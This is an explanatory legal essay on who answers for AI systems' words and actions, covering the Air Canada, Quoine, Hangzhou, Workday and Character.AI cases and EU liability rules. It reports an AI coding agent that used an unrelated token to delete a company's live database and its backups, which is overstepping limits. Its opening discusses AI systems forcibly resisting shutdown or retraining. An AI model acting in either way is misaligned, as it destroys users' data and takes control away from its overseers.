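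Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) propose giving advanced AI systems a few rights, mainly to protect humans. They are concerned with future systems whose goals conflict with ours. Humans could switch such a system off or retrain it, and the system could try to stop them by force. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

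They think that the right to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs could change this. Suppose an AI system designs medicines for a hospital and gets paid in computing time that nobody may take away. If it attacks, it loses all its future income, and the hospital loses its future medicines. As long as both expect to keep trading, peace may be worth more to them than a successful attack. A law against cruelty to AI systems would not have the same effect, because it would give the two sides nothing to trade.

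These rights could also help with liability. If an AI system owned computing time or money, a court could order it to pay damages, and the threat of a fine might deter it. Krook reports that Salib and Goldstein have since worked with Yonathan Arbel on the problem that AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would group all the agents working for one user. The A-corp could make contracts and pay fines, and a court could bankrupt it if its agents caused enough harm.

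The argument depends on AI systems having stable goals and caring about the future. It may hold for the systems Salib and Goldstein imagine, but an agent whose session ends once it has booked a gym class has no future income to protect. The experiments with threats are also discouraging, since several models barely changed their behaviour when punishment or discovery became more likely.

Another danger is that an AI system good at business could become rich enough to influence politics or pay people to protect it, and might then have much less need for peace with humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that even very capable systems would gain by leaving some work to humans, just as a surgeon who types quickly still employs a secretary. But the surgeon might stop employing the secretary if software could do the typing for almost nothing.

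An A-corp may be unable to compensate accident victims, which is also the main weakness of a company that has an AI agent but almost no money. Bankrupting the A-corp costs its user little if the user can start another the next day. Krook therefore wants users to remain liable as well.

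## Air Canada's chatbot: when a business answers for what its AI says and decides

Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an AI system could one day pay for its own mistakes. In 2024, Air Canada argued, in effect, before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was already responsible for what it told customers. The airline lost, and businesses that blame their computers usually do. Courts have more difficulty when nobody wrote the rule that produced the computer's answer, or when one company supplied the software and another relied on it.

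### The bereavement fare

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look into a flight from British Columbia to Ontario. The site's chatbot said the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the family. According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot added that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Its answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the discount retroactively. Moffatt did not read that page, paid the full fare and applied for the discount afterwards, but an Air Canada employee refused it.

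Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. Air Canada replied that the correct information was on its website and that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase, the best known in the case, is the tribunal's paraphrase, and Air Canada may never have meant to claim that its chatbot was a legal person.

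The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. If the chatbot had been a separate legal person, it would have had no assets to pay Moffatt's damages.

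### How the tribunal found negligence

To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by a Canadian technology lawyer, quotes the tribunal's reasoning on reliance. The tribunal said Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust its "Bereavement travel" page more than its chatbot, or why they should check one part of the website against another.

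The tribunal awarded Moffatt the difference between the two fares, C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The finding of carelessness is the weakest part of the decision. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a company was careless, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman suggests that the airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the mistake happened despite reasonable care. Without that evidence, the result was close to strict liability. This is defensible in a small claim, since a customer can't find out how an airline tests its software. It also gives deployers a reason to keep records of their testing.

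Air Canada also mentioned its contract terms, but did not give the tribunal the relevant parts. A future defendant might do better by warning users that its chatbot can make mistakes. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, Sookman asks whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system that everyone knows to be unreliable. If it is not, a deployer could avoid liability by adding a warning, which costs much less than improving the chatbot. Courts could prevent this by giving little weight to a general warning when the chatbot gives specific advice about the company's own prices.

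We can learn less about modern AI from the case than many reports suggested. An Air Canada spokesperson said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI was available, so the bad advice may have come from an ordinary program. The tribunal also had no reason to consider whether an outside developer would share the blame. Meghan Bridges, a litigator, told National Magazine that Canadian courts have yet to decide whether an AI developer owes any duty of care to a customer who never bought its product.

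### How much authority the decision has

The Civil Resolution Tribunal usually hears claims of up to C$5,000, and a court can enforce its orders as if they were court judgments. But its reasoning does not bind the courts, or even the tribunal itself. In an unrelated dispute, one of its members described its previous decisions as "not binding", though persuasive. No judge took the Air Canada case away from the tribunal, although a judge can do so if a case raises an issue important enough to need a precedent, according to the Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Claims up to $5,000*.

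The principle is much older than Moffatt's case. In 1972, a US appeals court held an insurance company to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. In a later case about a website that copied property listings, a British Columbia judge wrote that "liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question". Both courts reasoned that a computer does what people have programmed it to do. The American judges concluded that if a computer does not think like a man, "it is man's fault". This reasoning is less convincing when the computer runs a model that has learned from examples, but a company can still be responsible for choosing to use such a model.

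### Contracts made by software

Moffatt claimed that Air Canada had been careless. A customer who can show that a company's software made a contract does not need to prove carelessness, because a party that breaks a contract is normally liable even if it was careful.

In the United States, the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two programs can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (West Virginia Legislature, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*), and a program can make one with a human.

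Suppose Priya tells an AI agent to restock her café, and it orders 400 kilograms of coffee from a wholesaler's automated system when she needed 40. Under Section 14 of UETA, she can't escape the contract merely because no human saw the order. A separate UETA rule sometimes lets an individual cancel after making a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct the mistake and the individual acts promptly. This rule would help Priya if she had typed 400 herself. It is much less clear that the rule helps when her own software made the mistake, so she has reason to set a spending limit before letting an AI agent shop for her.

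UETA calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official comments treat the program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. If Priya had sent an employee with authority to buy only 40 kilograms, and the wholesaler knew about the limit, she would not have to pay for 400. If the law treats her AI agent as a tool, it has no legal authority that it could exceed, so she would have to rely on another rule, such as the one on mistakes, to avoid paying.

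The drafters, who finished in 1999, assumed that programs would act only within preset limits. But they foresaw programs that could learn, and suggested that courts adapt the definition when such programs arrived.

### Quoine v. B2C2

The law on mistakes usually depends on what the parties knew, which makes it hard to apply when programs make the trades and neither party is aware of them at the time. Singapore's highest court dealt with this problem in 2020.

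B2C2 was a trading firm that used software to buy and sell virtual currencies on Quoine's exchange. Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd* explains that B2C2's owner, Maxime Boonen, wrote the program and included "deep prices", which were very favourable to B2C2, to protect the firm when market conditions were uncertain. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's outside price data, and most of the usual offers disappeared. Quoine's system then forced some customers who were trading with borrowed money to buy ether, a virtual currency, at whatever price was available. They bought it from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

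Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a mistake. The article *Algorithmic Contracts*, in the Singapore Law Review, explains that a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. The programs could not know anything, so the court looked at what Boonen had known. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* summarises the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only somebody who was mistaken would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. The court considered Boonen's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made.

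Four of the five judges found Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Boonen had chosen the prices to protect his firm and did not expect them to catch people making mistakes. The majority also thought that Quoine's customers had misunderstood how the exchange would work rather than a term of the contract, as Asia Law Network explains.

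#### Applying the test to a trained model

The judges framed their test for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen had also written the rule that produced the price. A language model has no comparable author, since its developer may have trained it on a huge amount of text without thinking about the transaction, and the user may have given it only a sentence of instructions.

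Suppose a hotel offers a $400 suite for $40 by mistake. While a traveller is asleep, their AI agent notes in its log that the price is probably an error, and books the suite. If the traveller had made the booking personally and thought the same thing, the hotel could probably cancel. But neither the traveller nor the model's developer knew about the mistake, so a strict application of the Singapore test might let the traveller keep the booking. A court could instead treat the log as evidence of the traveller's knowledge, though that would attribute to the traveller a belief that no person held.

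The test works better if the traveller told the AI agent to look for pricing errors, because a court can then consider the traveller's knowledge instead of the programmer's. Otherwise, the test favours users who give vague instructions and never read the agent's log. The phrase "should have known" may reduce this advantage, since a court could ask what the traveller would have learned by supervising the agent properly.

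Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would have asked the simpler question of what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. Almost anyone who saw a price 250 times too high would suspect a mistake. This question is just as easy to answer when a trained model made the deal, so it is probably the better test for AI agents. However, it would make businesses less sure that an automated sale was final.

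### The promise in Hangzhou

Judges in Hangzhou, China, had to decide whether a chatbot's promise bound its developer. In June 2025, according to Sixth Tone, a user named Liang asked the chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. (A legal commentary, CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, puts this in early 2025.) When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000* reports that the chatbot then offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for only 9,999 yuan.

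The court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* notes that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final. The court said AI lacks the capacity for civil rights and so "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent". Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make binding promises.

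The point about authority is the better reason, since China's e-commerce law makes businesses responsible for contracts their automated systems make. A court could reach the same result by asking what a reasonable user would have understood. Few people would think a technology company was seriously offering 100,000 yuan when its chatbot promised the money during an argument with a user. A customer would have much better grounds for believing a shop's chatbot that offered a 10% refund for a broken kettle.

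Liang also claimed compensation for the false information. The court classed the chatbot's answers as a service, to which China's strict product liability rules do not apply, so he had to prove fault and actual harm. He could not show that the false information about the invented campus had harmed him. The court also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation.

Moffatt's case was stronger on most of these points. Air Canada's chatbot was informing a customer about the airline's own fares, and Moffatt could use his ticket to show what relying on that information had cost him. The developer of a general chatbot has less control over each answer than an airline has over a description of its refund policy. The Hangzhou approach therefore gives such developers reason to warn users and take reasonable precautions, but little reason to do more.

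### Google's AI summaries

Warnings do not help people who never used the AI system. Google's AI Overviews, short summaries that appear above the search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. According to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), the court found that the AI had confused them with other companies. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) dates the court's order to 28 May 2026. The order is an interim injunction, which tells Google to stop making the false claims but does not award compensation.

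German courts usually hold a search engine liable for ordinary search results only after someone reports a clear violation, because the text belongs to other websites. The Munich court treated the AI summaries as Google's own content, so it held Google directly liable. It also rejected Google's argument that users should check the results themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

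Security Management reports that the judges denied the summaries free speech protection because an algorithm had produced them. That seems hard to reconcile with treating the summaries as Google's own words when somebody sues. But the denial made little practical difference, since German law gives false statements of fact very little protection.

The Munich and Hangzhou decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the plaintiffs sought different remedies. Liang wanted compensation for a mistake he could have checked, while the publishers wanted Google to stop spreading a falsehood to other people. A German court can order that without finding the defendant at fault.

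Liability can depend partly on whether the audience believes what an AI says. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had realised within about an hour and a half that the story was untrue. People who read a search summary may never check it, so the Munich publishers were at greater risk of harm.

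Google announced an appeal and called the decision "not yet final". If the ruling stands, Google will have reason to leave out summaries that accuse a named business of wrongdoing unless the sources clearly support them. Some accurate warnings about scams would probably disappear as well.

### Mobley v. Workday

The Air Canada and Google cases concerned statements their systems generated, while Workday, an American company whose software helps employers manage job applications, is in court over decisions its software allegedly made.

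Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers. His main surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody intended it. These claims avoid the question of whether software can intend to discriminate.

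Workday's obvious defence was that it had never been Mobley's prospective employer. But federal employment discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' legal agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday did not recruit candidates for employers.

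Lin relied on the allegation that employers had handed Workday's software a traditional part of their job, rejecting applicants. An outside recruiter paid to do that could be an employer's legal agent, and Lin saw nothing in the statutes that made software different. She read the complaint as alleging that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not become a legal agent if an employer used it to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone over forty, because the program would only be carrying out the employer's decision.

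#### Why the legal agent is the company

Mobley's complaint says that "Workday, Inc. acts as an agent", which makes the company the agent, not its software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that American courts often follow, treats agency as a relationship between persons, in which one agrees that the other will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. Its commentary says that a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is an instrument of the person who uses it. The Ninth Circuit took much the same view of Perplexity's shopping assistant. Chang's essay ends with the claim that "the algorithm was always the agent", but its legal argument is about Workday.

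Workday could object that the employers do not control how it screens applicants, since they cannot inspect its scoring rules. Chang answers that a principal needs only a right of control, even if it seldom uses it. Employers can override a rejection, change the settings or cancel the contract. This answer is correct but incomplete, because customers can cancel almost any service, yet most suppliers are not their legal agents. The stronger argument for Mobley is that employers delegated part of their own hiring decision to Workday.

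Chang therefore proposes classifying vendors by how much weight their software's output carries. A vendor whose software only stores applications would be supplying a tool, while one whose software rejects people before any human sees them would be a legal agent. Products that only recommend candidates are harder to classify, but Chang would treat the vendor as a legal agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendations. This theory would not cover the developer of an open-source model, because an employer that downloads the model has not delegated anything to its developer.

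This test gives vendors a reason to leave the final decision to recruiters, though that may not make hiring fairer. A recruiter with 500 applications and a ranked list may look at only the top twenty. Courts would need evidence of what recruiters actually do, and vendors would have some reason to avoid collecting it.

Making vendors liable still has a clear advantage. A vendor can compare results across thousands of employers, while each employer sees only its own applicants, so the vendor is better placed to notice that its software disadvantages older people. Employers remain liable too, and they can use their contracts with Workday to settle who finally pays. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has also barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026.

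#### Where the case stands

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated, or issued a final ruling that Workday is a legal agent. In her 2024 decision, Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. In May 2025, she provisionally let applicants aged forty and over join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

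Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Lin refused to let the company appeal that question early, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Mobley's race and disability claims rest on other statutes, so a win for Workday on this point would not decide them.

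On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two different companies built the disputed features, that each customer chooses which ones to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the applicants in the collective.

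The hearing on the age collective is due on 9 March 2027. If Lin breaks it up, its members would have to sue individually. Many would probably give up, because proving a statistical pattern is expensive and one lost job application may not be worth much in damages. Workday could then be an agent in law and still have little financial reason to look for bias in its software.

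## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the developer and the defective product

Derek Mobley can sue Workday under the federal discrimination laws only if it acted as the employers' legal agent. A person injured by an AI system may have a more direct claim against its developer if the system counts as a defective product. Megan Garcia made that claim against Character Technologies in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the company's chatbot was defective or whether it caused his death.

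### What Garcia alleged

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI characters, many of them created by other users. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded its developer, Character Technologies, in 2021. Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he came to depend on the app, became withdrawn and gave up basketball. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024.

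Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google for product liability, negligence and deceptive business practices, among other things. She objected to some of what the characters had said, but also to how the app worked. It did not check users' ages or let them filter out indecent content. The characters stammered and appeared to be typing, and many insisted they were real people when users asked.

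The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and considers only whether the law would then give the claimant a remedy. Conway dismissed the claim for intentionally causing emotional distress and let the others continue.

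This was far from a finding of liability. Conway thought, for example, that Google's internal research on its chatbots' risks could support an inference that it knew Character.AI was defective. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway couldn't consider any evidence of what Google had done about those risks afterwards.

### Product, service or information

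Strict product liability developed around physical goods. The legal summary that Florida's courts follow gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. Software was hard to fit into this category. Programmers wrote much of it for a single client, which made their work resemble a professional service, like a lawyer drafting a contract, and professionals are normally liable only if they are careless. A lot of software also delivers information, and courts have been reluctant to hold authors and publishers strictly liable for the ideas they print.

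In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. It accepted that an aeronautical chart could be a product, since a pilot uses it much like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be one too.

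Conway drew a similar line, holding that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court in that case had treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked.

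The missing age check is clearly on the product side of this line. The stammering is harder to place, because building it into every character is a design choice, but a novelist who writes a stammer is expressing something. Training shapes almost everything a language model produces, so a good lawyer can describe nearly any harmful answer as a design flaw. The claimant's proposed remedy may help to distinguish the two, since an age check leaves adults free to read what they like, whereas a rule that no character may mention death would restrict ideas for everybody.

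If courts apply the line strictly, developers will have more reason to add age checks and filters than to improve what their models say.

### Free speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words because users had a right to receive them. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, speech has to express something. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 social media case whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a language model.

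The free speech group FIRE calls this analysis "cursory" in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some merit, because a reader can learn from a text no matter what produced it, and Conway had just let the company assert a right that belongs to readers. But Garcia's case did not depend entirely on this point, because a claim about a missing age check restricts speech much less than a claim about the words themselves.

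Conway added in a footnote that the chatbot is not a "person" and so has no constitutional rights of its own.

### Google as the maker of a component

Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model behind Character.AI and supplied the computing power to run it. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building the component into a product and this made the product defective. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough for this claim to continue.

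Many AI apps run on a model from another company, so plaintiffs could use the same argument against the model's developer when the app's maker has no money. But the argument puts a developer at more risk if it helps a customer build an app than if it sells access to its model and asks no questions.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

The defendants had no automatic right to appeal, and in July 2025 Conway refused to certify an early appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). So no higher court has reviewed her reasoning, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

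In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle the case. The court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to settle lawsuits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court papers did not disclose the terms.

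Character.AI announced on 12 October 2026 that it had filed for bankruptcy. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims have to share what is left with its other creditors. A developer can therefore become unable to pay damages, however much the law favours victims. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that took back the founders and dozens of other employees, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). For anyone with an unsettled claim, suing Google under the component theory may now be worth more than the claim against Character.AI itself.

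### Testing a design that nobody specified

Even if an AI system is a product, the claimant must prove that it was defective. American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other test requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, such as an approval step in the gym case. Florida's supreme court kept the consumer expectations test in a 2015 asbestos case, so a claimant in Florida may offer an alternative design as evidence but does not have to.

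Suppose Elena buys an AI agent to run her home and tells it to cut her energy bill. While she is away in January, it switches off the heating. The pipes freeze and burst, causing $40,000 of damage. Nobody at the developer wrote a rule about heating or expected this to happen.

Under both tests, liability depends on the product and not on what its maker intended. It is therefore a poor defense for the developer to say that it never designed the agent to do such a thing, though this would be a good defense to a criminal charge that required intent. The design consists of the developer's choices about how to train the agent, which devices it could control and when it had to ask permission.

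Elena would probably satisfy the consumer expectations test, since most people would expect a home assistant not to let the house freeze. But California's courts apply the test only where people know from ordinary experience how safely a product should perform, and few people know this about, for example, an AI agent that manages a chemical store.

As an alternative design, Elena's expert could propose a simple check that stops the agent from letting the temperature fall below 5°C without her approval. If the agent runs 100,000 homes and two of them flood each year, the check would prevent $80,000 of damage annually. If the check costs $20,000 a year, including the nuisance to users, leaving it out looks unreasonable. Retraining the model for $5 million would be much harder to justify, unless it prevented many other accidents.

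The expert would also have to show that the check would have worked. An AI agent may behave differently each time, so one rerun proves little, but the expert could simulate the same January a thousand times with the check and a thousand times without it. The expert would not need to explain why the model switched off the heating. Claimants will therefore tend to propose limits outside the model, and developers have the most reason to add such limits.

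Elena could also argue that the agent had a manufacturing defect, meaning it departed from its maker's own design, as a cracked bottle does. She would not then have to propose an alternative design. This would be a respectable argument if the developer had published rules forbidding the model to damage a user's property. But every copy of the model has the same flaw, so most courts would probably treat it as a design defect.

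#### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. The claimant must show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway accepted this as enough at that stage.

Elena might say she would have set a minimum temperature if she had been warned. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not have led her to do so, but a specific warning about heating might have. In Florida, she would lose this claim if there was such a warning but she had not read it, or if she already knew of the risk. As people learn how unreliable AI agents can be, failure-to-warn claims will get harder to win.

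### The Florida State University lawsuits

The same questions are now before a federal court in Tallahassee. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Her lawyers say the company was negligent in making a chatbot without the ability or willingness to push back harder against the alleged gunman (News From The States, 2026). A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August, claiming that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026). Unlike the prosecutors in Florida's criminal investigation, the plaintiffs do not have to show that OpenAI wanted the crime to happen.

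In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one woman's case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it moved to dismiss three lawsuits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Law360 also reported that Chabba's widow disputes the company's free speech defence. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

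If ChatGPT is a product, people who never used it could bring strict liability claims, because Florida extends strict liability to foreseeable bystanders. Conway's decision helps these claimants less than it helped Garcia, who could point to a missing age check. The gunman allegedly got information about weapons and about when the campus was busy, which looks more like the contents of the mushroom encyclopedia. The claimants' better argument is that ChatGPT had no reliable way to recognise a plan spread over many messages and stop helping. They would then have to show that a safer version was feasible and would not refuse too many legitimate questions from hunters and students. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before Congress, would class AI systems as products.

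OpenAI's point about a third party's crime is stronger, but it is not a complete defence. People generally have no duty to prevent a stranger's crime, and the claimants face the same causation problem that prosecutors would in a manslaughter case. But in 1997 Florida's supreme court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. The clerk had dealt with the buyer in person, while no OpenAI employee is known to have read the gunman's chats before the attack. In a negligence case, the claimants can answer that OpenAI should have built a system that noticed the danger. The strength of that argument will depend on what the messages revealed when read together.

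### The EU's new product liability rules

EU legislation treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on the developer's servers. The 2024 Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Information is not a product under the directive, so the rules don't cover bad advice in an e-book, and European courts may have to draw much the same line as Conway did. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity. This exemption may cover OpenClaw but not a model that a company sells.

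A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The developer of Elena's agent could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, if her country allows that defence. This would be difficult to argue, since researchers have known for years that AI agents pursue goals in unwanted ways.

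#### Evidence and presumptions

Elena would still have to prove the defect, her loss and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. American claimants can already get a lot of evidence this way, but many European courts have been reluctant to order disclosure.

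The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Elena need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, so it has good reason to keep test results and logs.

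#### Which losses count

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of data. It excludes property that people use only for work, and data that they use even partly for work. Elena could claim for her flooded house and her lost family photographs, but a shop could not claim for flooded stock.

Purely financial losses are not covered either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. A deployer that puts its brand on another company's model is therefore liable for injuries, which gives it a reason to test the model first. The rule gives much less protection to people whose AI agents mainly handle money.

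#### Updates

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new rules remove this defence if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If an update in March makes Elena's agent more aggressive about saving energy, the developer is responsible for the result. Developers therefore have reason to test updates as carefully as new products. A developer that hands over its model and gives up control faces less risk of liability, which could make abandoning a product more attractive than maintaining it.

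#### National laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If Elena's country misses the deadline, she normally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. A court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, but an old statute written only for physical goods may still not cover software.

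### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect EU governments and the European Parliament to agree on it. Critics blamed a wider push to cut regulation.

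Some lawmakers now want to revive the idea. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the debate to recent incidents with AI agents, including some during testing. The Product Liability Directive would be little help with those. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face during an internal test, not as a product on the market, and the directive also doesn't cover business data. Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary national law, where it would usually need to prove fault without the proposed presumption.

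*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, disagree about new rules. A Green member of the European Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." This is a fair reply to the claim that liability stifles innovation, but it is a poor example of a gap in the law, because the Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers and will cover AI agents that flood houses. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening program would be a better example, because the directive does not compensate someone who has lost only income.

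## The PocketOS deletion: dividing a loss among developer, toolmaker, host and user

The EU's new directive also would not have helped a company that lost its business records, as PocketOS did on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small American company that makes booking software for car rental firms, and an AI coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. At least four parties could have prevented the loss, including PocketOS itself.

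### What the agent did

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the same model as in the gym case. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud host Railway.

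To do so, it needed a token, a kind of password that programs use to give commands to an online service, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes.

The volume held the live database. Railway stored each volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too, and PocketOS's newest remaining copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

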